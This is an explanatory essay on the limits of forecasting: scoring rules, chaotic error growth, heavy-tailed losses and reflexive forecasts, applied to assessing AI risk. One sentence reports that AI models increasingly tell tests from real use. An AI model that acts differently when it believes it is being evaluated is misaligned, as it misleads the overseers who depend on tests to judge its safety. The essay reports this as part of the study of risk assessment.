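# The limits of foresight in AI risk assessment

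## What does it mean for prediction to have a horizon?

Forecasts of complex systems, such as the atmosphere, an economy or a new technology, become less accurate the further ahead they extend. The forecast horizon is the point beyond which they are no better than a crude guess from past experience. The idea comes from the study of weather. It matters for AI risk assessment because companies, governments and researchers have to judge systems that do not exist yet and harms that have mostly never happened. To find out how far ahead they can forecast, they first need a way to measure a forecast's accuracy.

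### Scoring a forecast

"It may rain tomorrow" can hardly turn out false. "An 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is more useful, but a dry day doesn't refute it. Judging probability forecasts requires a batch of them and a rule that gives each one a numerical score.

Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score, which comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores below that. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation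 and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and another site, Metaculus, uses the log score.

A score means little without a baseline, the forecast that someone with no special insight could have made. "No change from today" is one baseline and "the trend continues" is another. A third is the base rate: how often events of this kind have happened in a chosen group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Skill is the improvement over the baseline:

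skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Skill of 1 means perfection, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

Take a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, and a forecaster who issues three forecasts.

| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Outcome | Brier score | Brier score of the 30% base rate | Log score | Log score of the 30% base rate |
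|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.22 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| Wednesday | 40% | dry | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.07 | 0.223 | −0.28 | −0.64 |

The forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.07/0.223, or about 0.69, even though the base rate did better on Wednesday. Three days are too few to rule out luck. Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.42 for the base rate. Their skill is about 0.55, but ten forecasts is still a small sample.

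The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. Suppose the forecaster had given Monday's rain a 1 percent chance. The Brier score would be 0.98 and the log score −4.6. At 0.1 percent, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score falls to −6.9. At zero, the log score is negative infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can't bet again. The difference matters a good deal for rare disasters, because the Brier score hardly separates someone who thought a disaster unlikely from someone who all but ruled it out.

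Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Someone who believes rain has a 70 percent chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by announcing certain rain.

Comparing scores across different sets of questions is harder. If an event happens with frequency *f*, a forecaster who always states *f* gets an average Brier score of *f*(1 − *f*). This baseline is 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, so a score of 0.09 is much better than the baseline in the first place but only matches it in the second. Dividing scores by the baseline helps, but MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

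Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent occur. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began tracking political experts' predictions in the 1980s. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said that when these experts were 85 percent confident, they were typically right roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any skill, for example by saying "30 percent" every day in the town above.

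What earns skill is telling one day from another, which statisticians call resolution. The average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − resolution + miscalibration

The first part is the base rate's own score, so a forecaster beats the base rate only when resolution is larger than miscalibration. As forecasts reach further ahead, the forecaster becomes less able to tell one day from another, and resolution shrinks towards zero. A forecaster who knows this moves their forecasts back towards the base rate, and their skill falls to zero. If they keep making forecasts far from the base rate, their skill becomes negative.

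### Where skill runs out

The lead time of a forecast is the gap between the day someone makes it and the day it refers to. The forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which skill is no longer above zero. (Terms vary between fields, and ecologists often write "forecast limit" for the same thing.)

Meteorologists have measured the prediction horizon most carefully. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) studied a year of ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble forecast runs the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to give a probability for each outcome. Buizza and Leutbecher compared these forecasts with climatology, the spread of weather seen at the same place and time of year over the previous two decades. They placed the horizon at the lead time where the ensemble's error stopped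 being significantly smaller than climatology's. For conditions at a given place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days on average. Meteorologists had long thought the limit was two weeks, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly.

Weather has no single forecast horizon, because the horizon depends on the quantity being predicted. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) gives horizons for northern-hemisphere temperature about a kilometre and a half above the ground of 23 days for a momentary value, 25 days for a two-day average and more than 28 days for an eight-day average. In the southern hemisphere, the horizon for a momentary value is only 16.5 days. Monthly averages of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific are predictable up to a year ahead. Averages have longer horizons because averaging cancels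 out the fast, small-scale fluctuations and leaves the slow ones.

A horizon also depends on the forecasting method and the baseline it is compared with. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, defines the horizon as the longest of seven lead times at which a model still beats a forecast of "no change". This definition is explicitly practical. A horizon of zero describes only the model tested, and a better model might predict further ahead.

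Past its horizon, even a sophisticated forecast can be worse than simply using the average. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the American ensemble system GEFS usually loses its skill for surface weather within one or two weeks, and that its skill for rainfall and surface wind is often negative after only one. These results differ from the European figures partly because surface weather is harder to predict than the air above it, and partly because Buizza and Leutbecher corrected their forecasts for the model's known biases before scoring them.

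A forecast with zero skill can still be useful. Nobody can say today whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month, but anyone can predict that July in Paris will average near 20°C and be wrong by only a couple of degrees in most years. That prediction has no skill in the technical sense because it is the baseline, but it is good enough for most purposes.

Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, address this by requiring three things before anyone states a limit: observations to check against, a scoring rule, and a tolerance for error. The tolerance can be the baseline's error, which gives the forecast horizon as defined above, or whatever error the user can accept. An error of 2°C may not matter to someone planning a walk, but it can matter a great deal to a farmer protecting a crop. So a forecast that beats its baseline can still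 be useless, and one that only matches it can be all that anyone needs. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that in their own results, the skill remaining close to the horizon is tiny and few users may be able to exploit it.

### Four states of knowledge

The July forecast for Paris works because we have records of many past Julys there. Baselines and scores both need a record of comparable cases. Many decisions lack such a record, and the terms for that situation predate the scoring rules.

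The next spin of a roulette wheel and the next fire are unpredictable, but their long-run frequencies are not. The wheel's design sets its odds, and a fire insurer can estimate the odds of a fire approximately from decades of claims. The economist Frank Knight called this "risk". An insurer who groups enough cases can turn the losses into a steady cost.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserves the word "uncertainty" for situations like that of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can list the outcomes and will form some estimate of their likelihood, perhaps even a percentage. But the decision is too unusual for anyone to collect a group of similar cases to check the estimate against.

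Knight's line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later summaries suggest. He conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, and that one could in principle count how many factory extensions had succeeded, but he doubted that anyone would act on the count. He also saw that one could group a person's judgments across all sorts of situations and check how often that person is right. Forecasting tournaments do more or less this. They can show whether a forecaster has a good record on one-off events, though not whether the probability given for any one of them was correct. Such a record may not carry over to questions of a different kind or to events much further off.

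RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how probable its various states are, or how to value the outcomes. For example, people planning a country's energy supply for the second half of the century may disagree about how the climate and the economy affect each other, what each technology will probably cost, and how much cheap power now is worth against damage later. Averaging their probabilities would resolve little of this disagreement, because the numbers come from different models of the world.

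*Unawareness.* Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody had considered that they might thin the ozone layer, so nobody had given that outcome even a low probability. Chemists first described the mechanism in 1974. In their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, the British economists Kay and King include this condition in the term, writing that people often do not even know what kinds of things might happen.

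Kay and King's term is broader than unawareness and also covers vague questions and ill-defined problems. In one of their examples, the Covid pandemic, people knew that pandemics were likely but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Because pandemics were a familiar category, a government could have stocked masks without knowing the city or the month. A planner who is unaware in the narrow sense has not thought of the category at all, and so has much less to work with.

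### What an AI risk assessment has to estimate

Assessors of AI risk try to work out what harm a system could do, how it would come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be. One worry is that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. The hazard in this case is a model with expert-level knowledge of pathogens and laboratory work. The pathway to harm is that someone with bad intentions gets access to the model, gets past its safeguards, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the weapon. Likelihood is the chance that all of this happens in a given period, and severity is the damage if it does.

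Insurers put the last two together in a simple model, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow for AI. The total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each harmful event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events in the period and each Z is the size of one loss. If events happen once every 50 years on average and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to supply the frequency and the range of losses, which requires knowing what kind of event they are estimating.

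The possible harms of a new medicine are usually familiar. For example, doctors who suspect that a drug harms the liver already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what follows from it; the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI is different, because some of its possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They sort possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those still unimagined. Assessors can assign probabilities only to the first two groups, so an estimate of total risk leaves out a part of unknown size. This omission is a stronger reason to distrust the total than to distrust the estimate for a specific pathway whose steps are known. How far to rely on any probability of AI catastrophe is itself disputed.

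AI risk assessment has to look ahead because developers decide whether to release a model before they can see what harm it does in public use. If they publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), they cannot recall them. Tests before release are an unreliable guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in such tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world. It adds that models have increasingly learned to tell tests from real use. The systems also change while people study them. The report estimates that, in the year before it was published, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour.

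Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to damage. Several developers faced a small version of this dilemma in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

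The dilemma is more severe when the forecast horizon is short compared with the time needed to respond. Suppose a regulator needs two years to write and enforce a rule. If forecasters can predict a dangerous capability three years ahead, the regulator can wait for their forecast and still act in time. If they can predict it only six months ahead, the regulator must start work 18 months before a forecast with proven skill is available, relying on weaker evidence, to have the rule ready when the capability arrives.

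## Why can better data and faster computers not extend the horizon without limit?

The useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade, to around ten days, according to figures cited in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (Brisch and Kantz, 2019). Satellites, better physics and faster computers produced that gain, and more of them will extend the range further, up to a point. But forecasts go wrong in several different ways, and better instruments help very little against some of them.

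### Errors that double

In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published a model with three equations. The equations contain no randomness, yet two runs that start from almost the same point drift apart until they no longer resemble each other. This sensitivity to the starting point is the defining feature of chaos.

While the gap between two such runs is small, it grows like compound interest, by a fixed proportion in each unit of time. If the initial error is δ and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

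T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is also 1 percent of the tolerable error, Δ/δ is 100 and the horizon is about 13.3 days. Making the measurements ten times more accurate extends the horizon to 19.9 days, a gain of 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so doubling the original horizon requires measurements a hundred times more accurate.

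The growth rate affects the horizon more than the measurements do, because it is outside the logarithm. With the same instruments, a doubling time of three days instead of two would give a horizon of 20 days, and a doubling time of a day and a half would give only ten. But forecasters can't improve the growth rate, because it is a property of the atmosphere. They can also be wrong about it, which is a large part of the difficulty in forecasting AI progress.

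Under this formula, extending the horizon requires much greater accuracy, but the horizon has no upper limit. A small enough δ would allow a forecast for next year.

### Why finer measurement brings less and less

Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These motions affect each other, so an error in an eddy spoils the forecast of its cloud and eventually that of the whole system.

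A finer grid of measurements removes the errors at one more level of detail. The remaining errors start at a smaller scale and have to grow more before they affect the forecast of a storm. But this extra growth happens quickly, because small features of the weather change quickly, so each refinement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

How much this time shrinks at smaller scales depends on how the wind's energy divides between large and small motions. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) show in *Atmospheric predictability* that the shrinkage follows from the units alone. If E(k) is the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance), the only combination of k and E(k) that gives a time is 1/√(k³E(k)). Over much of the range of smaller motions, energy falls off roughly as k^(−5/3). The time is then proportional to k^(−2/3), so each halving of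 scale divides it by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59.

Say that an error takes five days to spread from motions half the size of the storm to the storm itself. The step below takes 3.1 days, the next takes 2 days and the one after that 1.25. These four steps add up to 11.4 days, and all the remaining steps, however many there are, add only 2.1 more. The total is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

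or about 2.7 times the first term. Measurements of unlimited fineness would not get past it.

Brisch and Kantz found a similar limit by a different method. They used published experiments in which researchers slightly changed the starting state of the main American forecasting model and measured how fast the two runs diverged. Smaller errors grew at a faster rate, roughly 0.1 × E^(−0.63) per day, where E is the error as a share of its maximum. With such a rate, the horizon is finite however small the initial error. The table compares their fit with the simple doubling formula.

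| Initial error as a share of the tolerable error | Horizon if errors double every 2 days | Horizon if smaller errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 26.6 days | 15.8 days |
| approaching zero | no limit | 15.9 days |

Their data describe a weather model, and they read the points off a chart in someone else's paper. There is also some evidence from real fluids. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) identifies similar states in a laboratory flow and tracks how they diverge. It finds the different regimes of error growth that Lorenz expected.

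A finer grid can even shorten the horizon. Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, simulated a turbulent fluid at several resolutions and found that errors grew faster on finer grids. Their formula gives the longest horizon when the initial error is about a twenty-third of the tolerable error, and a shorter one if the grid is refined further. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula applies the fast small-scale growth rate until the error reaches the tolerable size, whereas errors in small eddies stop growing once they are as large as the eddies. Still, weather services do use fine grids for short-range forecasts. The German service runs its 2.2-kilometre model only 27 hours ahead.

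### How firm is the two-week limit?

Nobody has proved that the atmosphere has a finite limit of this kind. Leung and colleagues found that the argument depends on how steeply energy falls off towards small scales. If it falls faster than k^(−3), the steps no longer shrink and the limit disappears. They add that the limit would disappear if a model could resolve the tiny scales at which viscosity smooths the air, though they consider this impossible in practice.

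In *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024) report that they could not robustly recover the factor of 2^(2/3) from Lorenz's own figures. They add that whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the scales are divided into steps, and that Lorenz's 1969 model was linear and not chaotic. In their view, neither that model nor the later work built on it established an upper limit on predictability. Palmer, replying to the same critics in *Butterfly effects*, agreed that the limit had been neither rigorously proved nor disproved, but pointed to newer work that suggests an even stricter one. In the simplified turbulence model used in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), the random motion of molecules is enough to change the largest motions within a short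 time.

The familiar figure of two weeks goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory shows predictability must eventually decay but not how fast, and that the first ideas about the rate came from very crude models. Later simulations with better physics gave a horizon of 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

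The most direct challenge to these numbers comes from machine learning. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now match or beat physics-based models at ranges of up to about ten days, and they run thousands of times faster. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast, one of these networks, to test whether any starting state would have produced a good long forecast. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran the model, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases that they tuned against 32 days of weather, some skill lasted until day 33. By the stricter standard that meteorologists use for practical forecasts, it lasted 27.5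 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather of the following weeks. But Vonich and Hakim claim that such states exist. They argue that if errors in small eddies ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have tracked the real atmosphere for a month. They conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

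The tuned states may have corrected GraphCast's mistakes instead of errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same states to a second network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Some of that gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned information. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted the network. The forecasts improved by about as much, so the improvement alone can't show which source of error was corrected. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both networks. This narrowed the difference in improvement between the two from 64 percent to 10 percent, so at least part of the correction probably reflects the real atmosphere.

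Another objection is that these networks lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the initial error by a factor of a thousand. The small errors then grew rapidly in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer networks that produce ensembles. However, the study used a single start date, and only one of the four models tested began with small-scale errors low enough for a clear test.

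*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by different intervals. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days and showed no rapid growth of small errors. The version with one-hour steps showed something like that growth and stayed skilful for only two days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so accumulated model error may explain part of the drop. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a much simpler system, where they had full control of the training data. Networks trained on complete data behaved more like the true system but forecast its large-scale part about seven times worse.

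So a long horizon inside such a network is poor evidence of a long horizon in the atmosphere. The hindsight experiments weaken the case for a fixed limit at two weeks, but they don't show that a forecaster without data on next month's weather could forecast beyond it. Regional forecasts may be easier to improve. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale starting state, which better observations can reduce, may often limit these forecasts before errors at the smallest scales have time to spread upward.

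### Shocks that add up

In a chaotic system, small errors in our knowledge of the present grow into large errors in our predictions. Other systems would be hard to predict even if we knew their present state exactly, because new disturbances keep arriving from outside.

The simplest case is a gambler who wins or loses £1 on each toss of a fair coin. Wins and losses partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting sum grows with the square root of the number of tosses: £10 after 100 tosses and £100 after 10,000. If the tolerable error is £10, a forecaster who knows the starting sum exactly has a horizon of 100 tosses. If the forecaster knows it only to within about £1, the typical error after T tosses is £√(1 + T), which reaches £10 at T = 99, so exact knowledge extends the horizon by only one toss.

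The best forecast of the gambler's future winnings is their current level. This is also the "no change" baseline, so nobody can have any skill relative to it at any lead time.

Many quantities drift back towards an average after each shock, which makes them predictable for a while. If 90 percent of today's departure from the average remains tomorrow, 35 percent remains after ten days and 12 percent after twenty. The best forecast moves towards the average at the same rate and loses skill as it does. A faster computer would not slow this loss. Only knowing the shocks in advance would, and in human affairs the shocks include people's reactions to the forecasts.

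### Losses without a typical size

A forecaster can learn how bad shocks get when they are all of roughly similar size, but some losses vary so widely that even a long record is a poor guide. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, in which extreme losses are more common.

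The largest of n such losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If α is 1.5, collecting a hundred times as many observations makes the largest loss about 100^(1/1.5), or 21.5, times as large. By contrast, the tallest of 10,000 people is only about one and a half times as far above average height as the tallest of 100.

This makes the largest past loss a misleading measure of the worst case. After 100 losses with an exponent of 1.5, the record will typically be about 27 times the minimum loss. Roughly a fifth of the long-run average loss will come from larger events, which a planner leaves out by treating the record as the worst possible loss.

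More data improve estimates only slowly when losses are dominated by rare, extreme events. For losses with moderate variation, a hundred times as many observations make the estimated average ten times as accurate. For heavy-tailed losses with a tail exponent of 1.5, they make it only about 4.6 times as accurate. The exponent must also be estimated, mostly from the few largest events. If it could be anywhere between 1.2 and 2, the same hundredfold increase in observations could make the largest recorded loss anywhere from 10 to 46 times as large. An insurer's model of total losses is subject to all of this uncertainty.

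### Processes with no shortcut

Prediction can be slow even when a forecaster knows the starting state and the rules exactly and faces no outside shocks. Some long calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million without adding them one by one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most complex processes have no such formula. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes a system as computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to work through all n of them.

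Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. A faster computer helps with an irreducible process only in proportion to its speed. A machine that runs the steps ten times faster than they happen needs a tenth of the real time for any forecast, even if the question is simple.

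For most systems, computational irreducibility remains a guess. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that Wolfram does not seem to settle whether the shortcuts don't exist or people just haven't found them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can.

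Israeli and Goldenfeld also showed that irreducibility limits forecasting less than it seems to. Forecasters rarely need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some detail, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks directly. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces an apparently random pattern, but grouping its cells in threes and recording only whether all three are 1 gives blocks that follow a much simpler, easily predicted rule. Even rule 110 has a predictable summary, though a trivial one.

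### What stays predictable

Outside cellular automata, too, we can predict further ahead by giving up detail. Average temperatures, for example, stay predictable for longer than individual readings. But this only works when no single event has much effect on the average, so it works badly for heavy-tailed losses. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate.

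Slow variables also stay predictable for longer than the fast details around them. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* studies model systems in which a fast, small component disturbs a slow, large one. For a user who can tolerate large errors, the fast component hardly matters, and the slow one stays predictable far longer than the estimate T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, apply this in a neural network that forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. Its skill is comparable to that of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and it does better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

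Conserved quantities limit what can happen. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic, so its position soon becomes impossible to predict. But its energy can't increase unless someone pushes it, so it will never swing higher than that energy allows, and an engineer can build a safe enclosure without predicting its motion. A contract can also set a limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million knows the worst case for that policy, even if the damage has a heavy tail.

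All of these depend on conditions holding for as long as the forecast runs. The pendulum's bound fails if someone pushes it, and the average July in Paris shifts as the climate warms.

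## What makes societies and technologies hard to predict?

Shocks and heavy-tailed losses affect economies and politics as well as rivers and storms. But people, unlike storms, also react to forecasts and invent things, and several thinkers have argued that this makes societies unpredictable in ways that physical systems are not.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known of these arguments in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book directed against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws of history. In outline it runs:

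1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, is hard to deny. Someone trying in 1935 to forecast the military balance of 1960 would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. His second premise is that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge. He argued that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also claimed to have proved more generally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

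These premises support a narrower conclusion than step 3. They rule out describing a new idea before anyone has had it, but not predicting how often discoveries will come, how fast a product will get cheaper, or anything that new knowledge can barely affect. For example, everyone who will turn 60 in 2080 is already alive, so their number can't exceed the number of six-year-olds today, however much medicine improves. Popper accepted this, writing that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions and that his argument applied to history only as far as new knowledge influences it.

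Even the content of a discovery is sometimes partly predictable. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three unknown elements, including their approximate atomic weights, and other chemists found all three within 15 years. A defender of Popper can answer that Mendeleev already had the important idea, the periodic table, and was only filling in its gaps. That seems right, so Popper's argument is strong for new concepts but weak for progress within a known framework.

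The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre restated Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981). A Stone Age forecaster who predicted the wheel would have had to explain what a wheel is, and would have invented it by doing so. MacIntyre saw three other sources of unpredictability in social life. First, people can't predict their own future choices. A friend may be able to, but the friend can't predict their own choices either, so nobody can foresee a future that depends on everyone's. Second, generals, poker players and rival companies benefit from being hard to predict, and each has to guess what the others are guessing. Third, accidents can affect events, as Napoleon's cold supposedly did at Waterloo.

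Accidents limit social predictions in the same way that small errors and outside shocks limit weather forecasts. Strategy has no counterpart in the weather, but it makes individual moves harder to predict than averages. A good penalty taker chooses sides at random so that goalkeepers can't guess, yet the share of kicks that go left over several seasons may be steady. MacIntyre thought much of social life was predictable, because people keep to timetables, catch more colds in winter and live under the same laws of nature. He was disputing the claim that social science could find laws as reliable as those of physics.

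### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the thing it forecasts, which is called reflexivity. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described one form of it, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. If officials predict a wheat shortage, for instance, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent the shortage.

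A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this regress doesn't make a correct public forecast impossible. Say that commuters can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and each morning a radio station forecasts the percentage who will take the bridge. The more crowded the bridge sounds, the more people choose the tunnel. If P is the forecast, suppose the percentage who actually take the bridge is

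R(P) = 80 − 0.6P

When the forecast is 60 percent, only 44 percent go to the bridge. But when the forecast is 50 percent, 50 percent go, so the forecast comes true even though everyone has heard it and reacted to it. This is called a fixed point, a value for which R(P) = P, where P is the forecast and R(P) is the resulting outcome. A fixed point must exist whenever the response curve is continuous and stays between 0 and 100. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 100 it can't be higher, so the curve must meet the line where outcome and forecast are equal.

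Finding the fixed point is a separate problem. The table shows a station that announces the previous day's result. In the last two columns, commuters react more strongly, with R(P) = 110 − 1.2P (never below 0 or above 100), but the fixed point is still 50 percent.

| Day | Forecast, mild reaction | Outcome | Forecast, strong reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% | 60% | 38% |
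| 2 | 44% | 54% | 38% | 64% |
| 3 | 54% | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| 4 | 48% | 51% | 33% | 71% |

With the mild reaction, the station gets closer to the right forecast each day by trial and error, but with the strong one it gets further away. It could calculate the right forecast directly only if it knew the response curve. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people believe the forecast. Suppose half the commuters ignore the radio and 70 percent of those take the bridge out of habit. The correct forecast is then about 58 percent instead of 50.

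Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The bridge has no correct forecast if every commuter takes it when the station forecasts less than 50 percent and none do when it forecasts 50 or more. Perdomo proves that forecasters can stay calibrated even when people react this abruptly, by choosing their forecasts partly at random, but he also shows that such forecasts may be useless. For example, the station could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to announce 49.9 or 50.1 percent. Over a year, about half the commuters would take the bridge on average, as forecast, but the station would be wrong by about 50 percentage points every day.

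Forecasts can help cause the outcomes they predict. In a bank run, people copy what they expect others to do, so a forecast that 5 percent of customers will withdraw their money may come true, and so may a forecast of 90 percent. Either forecast would then get a perfect score, even though the forecaster hadn't foreseen anything. But a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster scores as badly as a false alarm. Where people react strongly to forecasts, a record of accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of foresight.

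Moore's law is the best-known case in technology. In 1965, Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years for 50 years gives 77 billion, and Apple's M1 Max chip of 2021 had 57 billion. Moore's success doesn't contradict Popper, because Moore could not have described most of the manufacturing methods that made this growth possible.

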